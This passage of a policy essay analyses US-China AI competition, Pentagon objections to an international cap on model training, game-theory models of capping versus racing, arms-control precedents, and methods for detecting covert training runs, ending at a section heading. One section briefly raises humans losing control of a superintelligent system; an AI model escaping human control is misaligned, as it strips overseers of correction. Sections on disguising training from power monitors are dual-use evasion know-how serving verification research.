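To benefit from a good AI model, a military also has to connect it to its data, train people to use it, buy the equipment that acts on its output, and learn from experience. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* describes a department that struggles to expand its impressive pilot projects, and argues that adoption will decide which military wins. American forces have gained experience by using AI tools in Venezuela and Iran, and a cap on model training would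 not take that away. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told Axios for *Anthropic ban may threaten the military's AI advantage over China* (2026) that extensive operational experience is one of the biggest differences between the US and Chinese militaries.

The premise is much stronger for cyber operations, where a better model is almost directly a better weapon. Anthropic's Mythos model, for example, can find unknown flaws in software and exploit them. The Pentagon had banned Anthropic's products after a dispute over restrictions on military use, but it let the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic espionage, keep using Mythos experimentally. A recently departed official told the New York Times that shutting off Mythos would have amounted to "unilateral disarmament", the same phrase Stanley later used about a slowdown. CIA director John Ratcliffe has compared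 AI's capabilities to "digital nuclear weapons".

The effect of a cap would depend on its terms. Under the MIRI draft, which restricts new training, the NSA could probably keep running Mythos in a monitored facility, but Anthropic could not train a more powerful successor. The United States would then lose the advantage it expected from the next model, and China would lose its own next model too.

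### How a cap would affect the lead

Officials agree that the United States is ahead but differ on the margin. Trump said in September the lead was about a year, which was "considered a lot". Experts consulted by the New York Times in August thought China was perhaps six months or less behind in the most advanced models, though probably years behind in making advanced chips. Such estimates are rough, and usually mean the time a Chinese developer needs to match what an American model can already do. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI, unlike planes and missiles, is not easy to count, and that tests of its capability are imprecise and often wrong. Singh adds that the figures come from companies that profit from them.

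The estimates are good enough to show why a one-sided pause worries the Pentagon. If Chinese companies keep improving at the same rate, a six-month American pause would halve a one-year lead and eliminate a six-month lead.

The effect of a cap on both countries would depend on where negotiators set it. If they set it at the size of the largest American model, American developers would have to stop there, while Chinese developers could continue until they reached the same size, perhaps six months to a year later. The American lead in model size would disappear even if everyone complied. If negotiators set the cap far below the largest existing models and let each country keep the ones it has, the United States would keep its better models, and the gap would remain until more efficient methods allowed small models to match them. This is one reason China might object to a low cap.

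The American lead is also shrinking even without a cap. Two legal scholars argue in Lawfare that AI knowledge is "leaky" because rivals quickly copy, reverse-engineer and distill it. Distilling a model means training another on its answers, which costs far less than repeating the original research. The Trump administration has accused actors in China of doing this to American models on an industrial scale. The Chinese company Moonshot AI recently released Kimi K3, a strong model that anyone can download. *Beyond the AI race* (2026), a China Daily commentary republished by Tsinghua CISS, cites Kimi K3 as a sign that China is no longer merely catching up.

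The question is therefore how much more of its lead the United States would lose with a cap than without one. The Lawfare article argues that racing ahead often speeds up competitors. If so, an American slowdown would also slow the companies that learn from American models, though it is unclear by how much. Companies can get close to the leader by copying, but to overtake it they must do their own research, which several Chinese companies can do.

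### Whether the United States could catch up again

A country that falls six months behind in a long competition can catch up, as China has done repeatedly. Officials who think the United States could not recover in time need a reason why a short gap would do lasting harm.

Some writers argue that the first country to build superintelligence could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead so great that no rival could resist it. The usual mechanism is an "intelligence explosion", in which each generation of AI improves the next, faster each time. A country that started six months behind might then end up too far behind to catch up. Rendall and colleagues describe the military fear that a superintelligent system might locate an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or design an impenetrable missile defense. Either would leave the enemy unable to retaliate with nuclear weapons.

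They also report doubts that an AI lead would be decisive or lasting. The political scientist James Fearon argues that states could adopt countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome, and others expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by two of the same three researchers, questions whether the winner could completely dominate the losers. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* criticizes Washington for basing policy on the assumption of a durable lead. Officials like to cite the atomic bomb as a precedent, but the Soviet Union tested its own only four years after Hiroshima.

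If superintelligence did give its owner such power, it would also be more dangerous to build. Rendall and colleagues warn that humans might lose control of a system far more intelligent than they are, and that a rival who expected to lose the race might go to war first. An official who cites decisive advantage as a reason to race should therefore count these dangers too. Sarah Kreps disputes the second danger, arguing in the Perry World House and RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that faster development could make relations between the powers more stable.

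In his memorandum, Hegseth described a race with no end in sight, in which the department must update its systems "faster than the enemy can adapt". In such a race, being behind matters mainly if a war begins before the country has caught up. That risk is real, because a defense department can't choose when an enemy attacks. The country might have to fight for some months with inferior AI, which would be serious in cyber operations and much less so where factories and training matter more. But that doesn't justify treating a lost lead as permanent.

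### The dispute over whether there is a race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at the University of Cambridge, thinks American policymakers have misunderstood China's aims. In a 2025 paper on the rhetoric of the AI race, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he called the story of a US-China race for global dominance largely "a fiction" and wrote that the actual race is mostly between American companies. He made the same case to a wider audience in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025). Artificial general intelligence is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most capable humans.

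Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026), by one of his co-authors, presents more evidence. China's main plan for spreading AI through its economy, the AI+ Initiative, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI. Beijing has not centralized control of the country's computing power, which a state program to build AGI would require. Chinese companies also spend far less. Zhipu AI raised about $2 billion from several funding rounds and a stock market listing, whereas Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* finds that Chinese developers are competing in ways other than racing to build AGI, except for the heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba, who do talk about AGI.

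The Transformer article also traces who benefited from the idea of a race. In 2017 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public funding. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Palantir and Scale AI warned about China while seeking Pentagon contracts, which they won. These interests are a reason to check the companies' warnings, but the warnings could still be true. Transformer has its own interests, since its main funder has close links with Anthropic, though the article also criticizes Anthropic's chief executive.

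OpenAI has claimed that China is "determined to overtake us by 2030", a line quoted in ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a dialogue between a believer in the race and a skeptic. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, an essay critical of racing, reports that advocates of racing commonly say China would race whatever the United States did. Chinese plans are good evidence against both claims as they concern AGI today, but weaker evidence about the future, because a government can change its intentions much faster than a rival can rebuild a lead. Rendall and colleagues are accordingly cautious and write that China does "not yet" appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

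Another reply, from a commenter in the online discussion *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse*, is that if AI brings only gradual economic and military gains, many governments and investors will see even more reason to race. The commenter deeply regrets this and wants governments to coordinate to end the race.

Ó hÉigeartaigh's evidence does little to weaken the Pentagon's position, because the Pentagon is mainly concerned with a different race. Hegseth never mentions AGI or superintelligence. He focuses on how quickly armed forces adopt AI, and there the Chinese military is plainly a competitor, whatever Chinese companies think about AGI. But caps would limit the largest models, where the evidence that China is racing is weakest. If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, Beijing could accept a cap without giving up much that it currently wants, so its consent is easier to imagine. He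 also fears that American talk of a Chinese race could persuade China to start racing.

### "Unilateral disarmament" and a cap on both countries

Stanley's phrase is a fair reply to some of the September proposals. Amodei wrote that the best way to slow development was to regulate all the leading American AI companies. He also called for global coordination, but American regulation alone would not bind Chinese developers. The voluntary pauses that Michael suggested would also involve only American companies, though the companies could end them whenever they liked.

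The fear of falling behind does not by itself justify rejecting proposals that would also bind China, such as Senator Sanders's. A US official who rejects a mutual cap has to argue either that China would cheat, which raises the problem of verifying its compliance, or that China would lose less than the United States by complying.

Hegseth's memorandum can be used to argue that a cap would hurt the United States more than China, although none of the officials quoted here has made that argument publicly. He told the department to exploit America's "core asymmetric advantages", which he listed as computing power, innovation in models, entrepreneurial dynamism, capital markets and data from two decades of military operations. A cap on training would sharply reduce the value of the first two, because a country with the most chips could no longer use them to train the largest models. Kwan Yee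 Ng, who works on international governance at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told Transformer that China's strengths include a strong industrial base and plentiful data from particular industries. A cap would not reduce those strengths, since China could put a modest model into a million drones without coming near the limit.

This is a better argument than Stanley's, because it would hold even if China obeyed every rule. But it is limited, because the United States would still have more chips for running models and so could run more copies at once. The United States would also start with better models under a low ceiling that let both countries keep their existing ones.

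There is some evidence that China would negotiate. Some Chinese officials have privately discussed forms of arms control for AI, according to the New York Times. Evan Medeiros, a former National Security Council official, said that Beijing could not be drawn into talks on nuclear arms or missile defense but seemed more interested in AI, because its leaders recognize "a gap in capability that may play to our strengths". If he is right, the lead that the Pentagon wants to protect also gives Washington bargaining power, which will shrink if China keeps catching up.

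### A two-player example

In a simple model from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on what others decide, two states each choose whether to cap their AI or to race, without knowing the other's choice in advance. What they choose depends heavily on how dangerous the technology is and how much they trust each other. The table gives the value of each outcome to one state, with higher numbers better. The other state faces the same values.

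| | Rival caps | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The state caps | 3 | 0 |
| The state races | 4 | 2 |

Suppose two rival states each choose whether to race or to cap their AI capability, and each scores the outcome, with higher scores being better. If the rival caps, a state gets 4 by racing and 3 by capping. If the rival races, it gets 2 by racing and 0 by capping. Racing is better either way, so both states race and each gets 2, although each would have got 3 if both had capped. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't solve it, because a state that was certain its rival would cap would still race to get 4 instead of 3.

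If the technology itself is dangerous, a state that races alone may lose control of what it builds. This lowers the value of racing alone, say from 4 to 2.5, while the other numbers stay the same. Capping is now better if the rival caps, by 3 to 2.5, but racing is still better if the rival races, by 2 to 0. The right choice therefore depends on how likely the rival is to cap.

Call that probability *p*. The average value of each choice is:

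- Capping: 3 × *p* + 0 × (1 − *p*) = 3*p*
- Racing: 2.5 × *p* + 2 × (1 − *p*) = 2 + 0.5*p*

Capping is better when 3*p* > 2 + 0.5*p*, which simplifies to *p* > 0.8. A state should therefore cap only if it is more than 80 percent sure that its rival will. At 90 percent, capping is worth 2.7 and racing 2.45. At 70 percent, capping is worth 2.1 and racing 2.35.

The threshold is high because a state loses much more by capping alone than it gains by capping with its rival. If it caps while its rival races, it gets 0 instead of the 2 it could have had by racing. If both cap, it gets only half a point more than it would by racing alone. The possible loss is four times the possible gain, so capping is the better choice only if the odds that the rival will cap are better than four to one.

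If Hegseth's ranking of the risks were applied to training, the danger in this model would be too small to push the value of racing alone below 3. Michael's dismissal of the "doom loop" implies much the same. Officials who believe this are reasoning correctly when they race, so a critic would have to convince them that the danger is greater. Even an official who came to fear the technology would still refuse a cap if he thought there was, say, a 40 percent chance that China would ignore it.

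The numbers are invented, and small changes to them shift the threshold. If racing alone is dangerous, two states racing together should be in danger too, yet the example gives that outcome a 2. Lowering it to 1 cuts the threshold from 80 to about 67 percent. The threshold falls by the same amount if racing together stays at 2 but a state that caps alone gets 1 instead of 0 because it can discover its mistake early and resume training.

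Adding Russia makes agreement harder. Suppose a cap is worth having only if both rivals observe it, and that they decide independently. If each is 90 percent likely to comply, the chance that both will is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent, just above the original threshold. If each is 85 percent likely, the chance is about 72 percent, which is below the threshold, so the state should race.

The model also puts the two states in identical positions and has them choose once, at the same time. But the United States is ahead and might value a joint cap at less than 3 because it would be giving up more. Real governments could also negotiate a cap in stages, make each step conditional on the other side's last one, and withdraw if it cheated. That would reduce the harm from misplaced trust, though a rival might use the early stages to prepare a violation.

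Finally, the model treats each state as a single decision-maker. In the United States, the White House, the Pentagon and several competing companies all influence how fast AI develops, and they value the outcomes differently. If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right that American companies are mostly racing one another, a company might keep going even when certain that China had stopped, unless Washington also made its American competitors stop.

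## Distrust of rivals' compliance

In the two-player example, a state should accept a cap only if it is more than 80 percent sure that its rival will too. Officials who lack that confidence usually believe that the rival intends to cheat and that nobody would catch it in time. A government's conduct under earlier treaties is evidence of its intentions. Whether anyone would catch a violation in time depends on instruments, access, and the size of whatever the treaty limits.

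Distrust justifies refusing a cap only if the rival would cheat and inspectors would fail to catch it quickly. If inspectors could discover a violation within days, a government could sign with a rival it distrusted, because the rival would gain almost nothing by cheating. If the rival had no wish to cheat, weak inspections would do no harm.

### What the American AI commission argued

The fullest official statement of both beliefs is *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter of the 2021 final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI). Congress created NSCAI as an advisory body in 2018, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it. The chapter explains why the commissioners opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons.

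The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence expected Russian and Chinese commitments to a ban on autonomous weapons to be "empty ones", so a ban would mainly put pressure on countries that obey international law, while the governments most likely to use the weapons recklessly carried on. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*, the commissioners thought a treaty would deny the weapons to the United States and its allies without affecting their adversaries.

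The chapter's evidence suggests that Russia and China are careless or secretive about autonomous weapons, but it doesn't show that they break their promises. Russia sent unreliable unmanned ground vehicles into combat in Syria, and a Chinese company exported an armed drone, the Blowfish A3, which it advertised as capable of lethal autonomous strikes. Neither country had promised not to do these things or published rules like the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons.

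The commissioners also thought that even an honest signatory could not prove its compliance. Inspectors would need access at short notice to the code inside weapons, and states would refuse because the code would expose how the weapons work.

Distrust of rivals' compliance is a much stronger argument against limits on autonomous weapons than against caps on training. A software update can make a remotely piloted drone autonomous without any visible change, whereas a training run of 10^25 operations occupies a thousand expensive chips for about four months.

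The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence wanted the United States, Russia and China to pledge that only humans would authorize the use of nuclear weapons, because even a pledge nobody could verify might reassure rivals. The commission also left room for limits on particular technologies once states could verify them. It recommended that the Defense and Energy Departments develop tools to show other countries that a weapon works as intended without revealing operational details.

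### Newer statements from the three governments

In May 2025 Ross Douthat of the New York Times asked Vice President JD Vance whether the government could pause AI development if it became dangerous. Vance said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause too. He was discussing a pause without inspections, so his answer doesn't show whether he would trust a cap with inspections.

Chinese officials have made promises about their own conduct more often than they have accused others of planning to cheat on AI limits. Li Chijiang, a foreign ministry arms-control official, told the 2026 REAIM summit that China would not engage in an AI arms race and would keep its policy transparent, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. He also urged all countries to give up their "obsession with absolute military advantage". The same article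 quotes a Beijing Daily reporter, who was not speaking for the government, listing fear of violations among the reasons neither China nor the United States signed the declaration.

Russia's clearest recent statement of this distrust concerns nuclear weapons. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces. He complained that the United States wanted to inspect Russian nuclear sites, as the treaty allowed, while, he claimed, NATO specialists were helping Ukraine equip drones that attacked Russian bomber bases. The suspension followed the collapse of several other agreements, including the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces and Open Skies treaties, as the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* recounts.

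Putin complained that inspections would help an enemy, which is a different worry from a rival cheating. None of the three men explained how a rival would evade a limit on AI.

### The Soviet biological weapons program

The Soviet biological weapons program is the best-known example of a major power signing a treaty and secretly breaking it. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons. Soon after the Soviet Union signed, its leaders set up Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian laboratories and factories that worked on weapons using anthrax, plague and smallpox. The whole program eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

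In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a violation of the Biological Weapons Convention but could not prove it. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons program only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist at Biopreparat, defected to Britain in 1989. Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992, twenty years after the Soviet Union signed the convention.

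The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, did not require states to declare their laboratories, and set no numerical limits on the germs they could keep. States could keep dangerous germs for peaceful or protective purposes, so the same equipment could be legal or illegal depending on what its owner intended. A government that suspected another of violating the convention could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

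The Biological Weapons Convention's complaint procedure still does not work. In November 2022 Russia asked the UN Security Council to investigate its allegation that the United States was supporting military biological work in Ukraine, which Washington denied. The request failed. Russia and China voted in favor, the United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. The United States also distrusts Russia. In its 2024 report on compliance with arms-control agreements, the State Department judged that Russia still had an offensive biological weapons program, which Russia denies.

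The Soviet case shows that Moscow was willing to break a treaty that nobody could enforce. It is weaker evidence about treaties with inspections, and it is not evidence about China. The INF Treaty of 1987, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles of intermediate range, did have inspections. Each side's inspectors watched the other destroy its missiles, nearly 2,700 in total. The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. The United States later accused Russia of testing a banned missile starting in 2008, and left the treaty in 2019. If the accusation is true, Russia began this violation only after the inspections had ended.

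Distrust can also encourage cheating. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons agency Biopreparat, later wrote that he had believed the United States had a secret program too until he toured American sites in December 1991.

In the 1990s governments negotiated an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would fail to catch violators and would endanger the secrets of its defensive research and its drug companies. In September 2025, however, Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI system for checking compliance.

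### Why inspections can be too dangerous to accept

The American objection of 2001 fits a general theory of why states rarely limit their arms. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that fear of cheating cannot explain this alone, because a state could prove its compliance by giving inspectors enough access to detect any violation. But inspectors who can confirm that a base contains no banned missiles can also learn how to attack it. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off.

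In their model, one state promises not to arm and another monitors it. The state that made the promise considers cheating in secret. Four quantities describe its choice, apart from the monitoring:

- *λ* is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in a given period.
- *G* is what the state gains if it succeeds.
- *k* is the cost of the attempt.
- *S* is the most that the deal can offer the state above what it would get without one, and it loses this if the deal collapses.

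Monitors catch an attempt that has not yet succeeded with probability *τ*. Leaving out a small discount for delay, the agreement can hold only if

[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

The left side is the chance that others discover the state's cheating, because it succeeds or gets caught, multiplied by what the state then loses. The right side is the state's expected gain from cheating, minus the cost.

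If *λ* is 0.2, *G* is 30, *k* is 1 and *S* is 10, the right side is 5 and the left side is 2 + 8*τ*, so monitors need at least a 37.5 percent chance of catching the attempt. If the technology becomes easier to acquire and *λ* rises to 0.3, they need about a 71 percent chance.

Inspections also have an upper limit, because beyond some level of access the inspecting state learns so much that it would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the agreement. If that limit is 60 percent in this invented example, a deal is possible in the first case but not in the second. Without such a limit, a deal would always be possible, however much the states distrusted each other.

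Iraq had ended its work on weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors until shortly before the American invasion in 2003. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein did this to protect himself. The inspectors needed to enter his palaces and question the security office that had hidden the weapons programs. That office also guarded his life, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials mostly took his obstruction as a sign that he had weapons. A defense ministry that kept inspectors out of its data centers might likewise be hiding something other than a violation.

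Between the world wars, the naval powers agreed to limit battleships but not aircraft or armies. Battleships took years to build in open shipyards, so spies could check the numbers without formal inspections. Civilian aircraft factories could quickly switch to making bombers, so an agreement on aircraft would have required inspectors. Britain refused inspections partly because inspectors would have seen how few weapons it had.

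The INF Treaty shows how negotiators can reduce the risk that inspections will expose military secrets. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realized that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own most sensitive factories. The final treaty gave inspectors much narrower access. At one Soviet plant, a sensor showed whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

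Coe and Vaynman's cases come from arms races that account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, so the trade-off is important, but not necessarily the only obstacle. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that two rivals must first be open to a deal, and that today's powers don't seem to be. An analysis in War on the Rocks offers a more hopeful view: states have reached agreements in tense periods as well as calm ones, and observers often misunderstand the effects of violations.

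### A classified run in a commercial data center

The severity of the trade-off depends partly on the technology. Agreements are easier to negotiate when outsiders can tell military uses from civilian ones, because inspectors need less access. They are also easier to negotiate when the technology is not integrated with other systems, because inspectors then learn little about other secrets.

The civilian and military uses of nuclear enrichment are hard to tell apart, since the same plant can produce reactor fuel or bomb material. But nuclear plants are few, and inspectors who visit them learn almost nothing about tanks or aircraft, so most states accept visits from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). By the late 1970s, when the superpowers tried and failed to ban anti-satellite weapons, civilian and military space technology were also hard to tell apart, and inspections could expose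 other military secrets. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to include the American Space Shuttle, which Washington considered a civilian vehicle. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify and that inspections would risk disclosing important secrets.

A ban on military AI alone would be very hard to check. A company's model for reading contracts and a ministry's model for reading intercepted messages could run on identical chips, and armed forces want AI in almost everything they do.

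A training cap avoids part of this difficulty because it applies equally to civilian and military models, so inspectors only need to find out how large a training run is. Coe and Vaynman mention that the powers could similarly have banned all motor vehicles between the world wars, so that inspectors would not have to tell civilian ones from military ones. That would have done far too much harm to the civilian economy. A cap would do the same kind of harm by denying large models to hospitals and software companies as well as armies.

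Suppose the ministry with the intelligence archive wants to run 10^26 operations despite a cap of 10^25. It rents ten thousand chips from a cloud company, in a data center that also serves banks and online shops. The building looks the same from outside. The company can truthfully say that it sells computing to thousands of customers, and the ministry can divide its work among several accounts. A rival government worried about such a run would have to suspect every large commercial data center in the country.

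To verify compliance, inspectors would have to learn how many chips each customer of a cloud company used and for how long, whether the chips were training a model or running one, and whether several small jobs were parts of a single large one. A defense ministry would worry that inspections could expose its files, its working methods, and the location of chips that a rival might later sabotage or bomb, and the cloud company would worry about its other customers.

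Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be safest at civilian sites, which hold few military secrets. A site loses that advantage when the defense ministry works there. If the ministry moved its work to a military base, inspectors could no longer mistake it for commercial business, but they would have to enter a site with many other secrets.

### How long a violation could go unnoticed

Breakout is a violation of a cap that gives the violator an important advantage before the other parties can detect it and respond. Suppose the United States leads China by *L* months when both accept a cap, and the United States stops while China secretly continues at its old pace. If American officials take *D* months to discover the violation and *R* months to restart, China gains *D* + *R* months, so the American lead survives only if *D* + *R* < *L*.

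The table takes *L* as six months, the lower end of Emil Michael's estimate.

| Months to detect | Months to restart | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | The United States leads by 3 months |
| 3 | 2 | The United States leads by 1 month |
| 4 | 3 | China leads by 1 month |
| 12 | 3 | China leads by 9 months |

The time needed to restart development matters as much as the time needed to detect a violation, and a treaty can lengthen the restart. If the United States had to wait out the twelve months' notice in the MIRI draft, it would lose a six-month lead even if it discovered the violation on the first day. Washington could restart faster by keeping its chips installed and its research teams together, but Beijing would then fear an American breakout. China would be in a worse position because it already trails. If the United States secretly continued for seven months, a six-month gap would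 grow to thirteen months.

The example assumes that a violator keeps its old pace. If secrecy halved that pace, seven months of cheating would yield only three and a half months of progress, and the United States would still lead by two and a half months. Instead of racing, the other side could also impose sanctions or attack the data center. Those responses might deter a violator better than a restart, although attacking another nuclear power's territory would be extremely dangerous.

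### How a fixed cap weakens

Gains in training efficiency also make violations harder to detect over time. If efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, a capability that needs 10^26 operations today will need 10^26 ÷ *g*^*t* after *t* years. The requirement falls tenfold, to 10^25, when *g*^*t* = 10, which gives

*t* = log 10 ÷ log *g*

A tenfold improvement takes about 2.1 years at MIRI's threefold annual rate and about 1.3 years at a sixfold rate. After that, a cap fixed at 10^25 would permit a capability that it keeps out of reach today, without anyone cheating.

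Negotiators could lower the treaty's cap each year, but if the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold annually, they would have to cut the cap by two-thirds every year to hold capability steady, and every government would have to accept each cut. Inspection would also become harder. Ten thousand H100 chips need about four months to perform 10^26 operations. Once the same capability needs only 10^25, a thousand chips in a much smaller building can reach it in the same time.

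A cap might slow efficiency gains, because researchers find many of them through large experiments. Nobody knows by how much, so some proposals would restrict research too. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) catalogs 28 possible ways to check compliance with such rules, including several for finding covert projects. Research is harder to observe than chips, since much of it consists of small experiments and people thinking.

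### What verifiers could detect

Researchers have proposed increasingly specific ways to detect cheating, in reply to the claim that nobody could. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the work into three tasks: watching the chips that states declare, tracking new chips from the factory, and finding existing chips that someone has hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten work for the Existential Risk Observatory, which wants international limits on AI. They assess only technical feasibility, not legal obstacles or objections about sovereignty.

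Tracking new chips looks like the most promising way to verify compliance. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors. Three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a registered data center, and governments could stop production at any factory that refused inspection. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) judges tracking chips from the factory more effective than searching for undeclared data centers. But China is building up its own chip industry, so inspectors would need access to Chinese factories as well as Taiwanese ones.

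The millions of chips already in use are a bigger problem. Epoch AI, a research institute, located facilities that hold about 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips, Koopmanschap and Barten report. It traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, and attributed about 1.1 million to China in general and about 3.4 million to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. If those 3.4 million chips were as powerful as the H100, a state that hid just 1 percent of them could assemble three clusters of 10,000 chips each. Epoch AI used only public information and looked only for large sites, so intelligence agencies could presumably find more.

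Satellites can find large data centers by their cooling equipment. This method is reliable above about 10 megawatts, the power that roughly ten thousand H100 chips use, but may fail below that. The ministry's run of 10^26 operations in four months would need about that many chips, so it is at the edge of what satellites can detect. With five thousand chips, a violator would probably escape notice, but the run would take about eight months. After a tenfold gain in efficiency, the same capability would need about one megawatt for four months. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips is the first of the three tasks to become impossible as the necessary computation falls.

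At declared sites, the main difficulty is telling training from other work. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) describes an experiment that used a current sensor clipped around the power supply of an Nvidia H200 chip to record 930 five-second samples. The researchers' software distinguished training from running a finished model and from non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even on models it had not seen. When they disguised training in four ways, a detector prepared for other disguises caught at least 99 percent of it under three of the four. The experiment covered one chip in a laboratory, and a data center has thousands.

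A meter on the building's main supply would be much simpler to install. During a large training run, all the chips calculate together and then exchange results, which takes less power, so the building's power use rises and falls about once a second. Power use doesn't follow this rhythm when a system is answering customers' requests.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated such a meter and a method for tracking the rhythm as it speeds up or slows down. When the operator did not try to hide training, the method caught at least 96 percent of runs from five-minute recordings, with a 1 percent false-alarm rate. Of the eight ways to hide that they tried, only varying the amount of work enormously from one step to the next worked, hiding up to 73 percent of the five-minute recordings. Over a full day, the method still caught at least 87 percent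 of these runs, with a 0.1 percent false-alarm rate.

In small tests, hiding also made the model learn less efficiently, so the operator needed 93 to 267 percent more computation to reach the same result. If that held for large models, and if progress depended only on computation, a violator would advance at between a quarter and half of its normal speed. A complying state with a six-month lead could then take about 12 to 22 months, instead of six, to detect the violation and restart its own work before losing that lead. Nobody has tested either assumption at scale.

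False alarms would be a diplomatic problem even at these low rates. If verifiers ran the day-long test every day at 100 sites, they could expect about 37 false alarms a year, and each might look like an accusation. Other equipment with a regular cycle can also trigger the detector. Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real data center. Their method detects chips that work in step, so training organized differently might go undetected.

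These methods could reduce the detection time, *D*, to days at a declared site. At a hidden site, it would depend on spies, defectors and luck. The Soviet program lasted nearly two decades before a defector revealed its scale.

### What a defense ministry would have to reveal

Scher and colleagues propose continuous on-site verification of how declared data centers use their chips, including measurements of power, heat and network traffic. They compare this with the IAEA's round-the-clock surveillance of nuclear plants. The comparison is fair for how closely inspectors can watch a site, but a data center, unlike a reactor, can hold a ministry's intercepted messages. A rival would learn something different about a military site from each method.

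| Method | What the ministry would disclose | How a rival might use it |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chips | Number, type and location | To estimate its computing power and choose targets |
| Meter on the main supply | When the site trains models and how much power it uses | To notice unusual activity before an operation |
| Sensors on individual chips | Detailed patterns of activity | To learn what kinds of model it runs |
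| Repeating part of a declared run | Code and training data, unless a trusted machine does the checking | To copy the model or learn what intelligence the ministry has |
| Resident inspectors | Layout, staff and security routines | To recruit agents or plan sabotage |

Like the INF sensor, the meter checks one narrow thing and reveals little else. It would show that the ministry was training something and, with a count of chips, would give an upper limit on the number of operations. It could not show whether today's run continued one from last month. Checking that would probably require records of the training itself, which the ministry would most want to protect.

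Researchers have proposed ways to verify those records without reading them, such as cryptographic proofs of what a chip has computed. A ministry would still have to trust that the proof leaked nothing and that the checking equipment contained no hidden transmitter, while its rival would have to trust that the equipment could not be fooled. Both sides could also ask a neutral agency to inspect and report only whether each had complied. Coe and Vaynman point out that this works only if both trust the agency to be impartial and to keep spies out, and the CIA's penetration of the Iraq inspections gives governments reason for doubt.

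Inspections would probably reveal more new information about China than about the United States, because outsiders can already learn a good deal about American data centers. Epoch AI confirmed details of the sites it found partly from building permits and company documents, which are easier to obtain in an open society. During the Cold War, the United States believed that its openness put it at a disadvantage, so it pressed for inspections while the Soviet Union resisted them. A Chinese refusal to admit inspectors would therefore be poor evidence that Beijing meant to cheat, but the Pentagon would still have no way to check whether it was cheating.

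## Intelligentized warfare in Chinese military doctrine

Perfect verification of a cap on AI would remove one of the Pentagon's main objections, but the People's Liberation Army (PLA) would still have its own reason to refuse. Since 2017 Xi Jinping has urged the PLA to prepare for intelligentized warfare, the Chinese term for war in which AI shapes sensing, command, weapons and the speed of decisions. He has made intelligentization the last stage of a modernization program that runs to mid-century, so a Chinese officer could easily see a limit on AI as a limit on the whole force's future.

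Analysts have to infer this reason from what Chinese officers write about the uses of AI.

### Mechanized, informatized and intelligentized war

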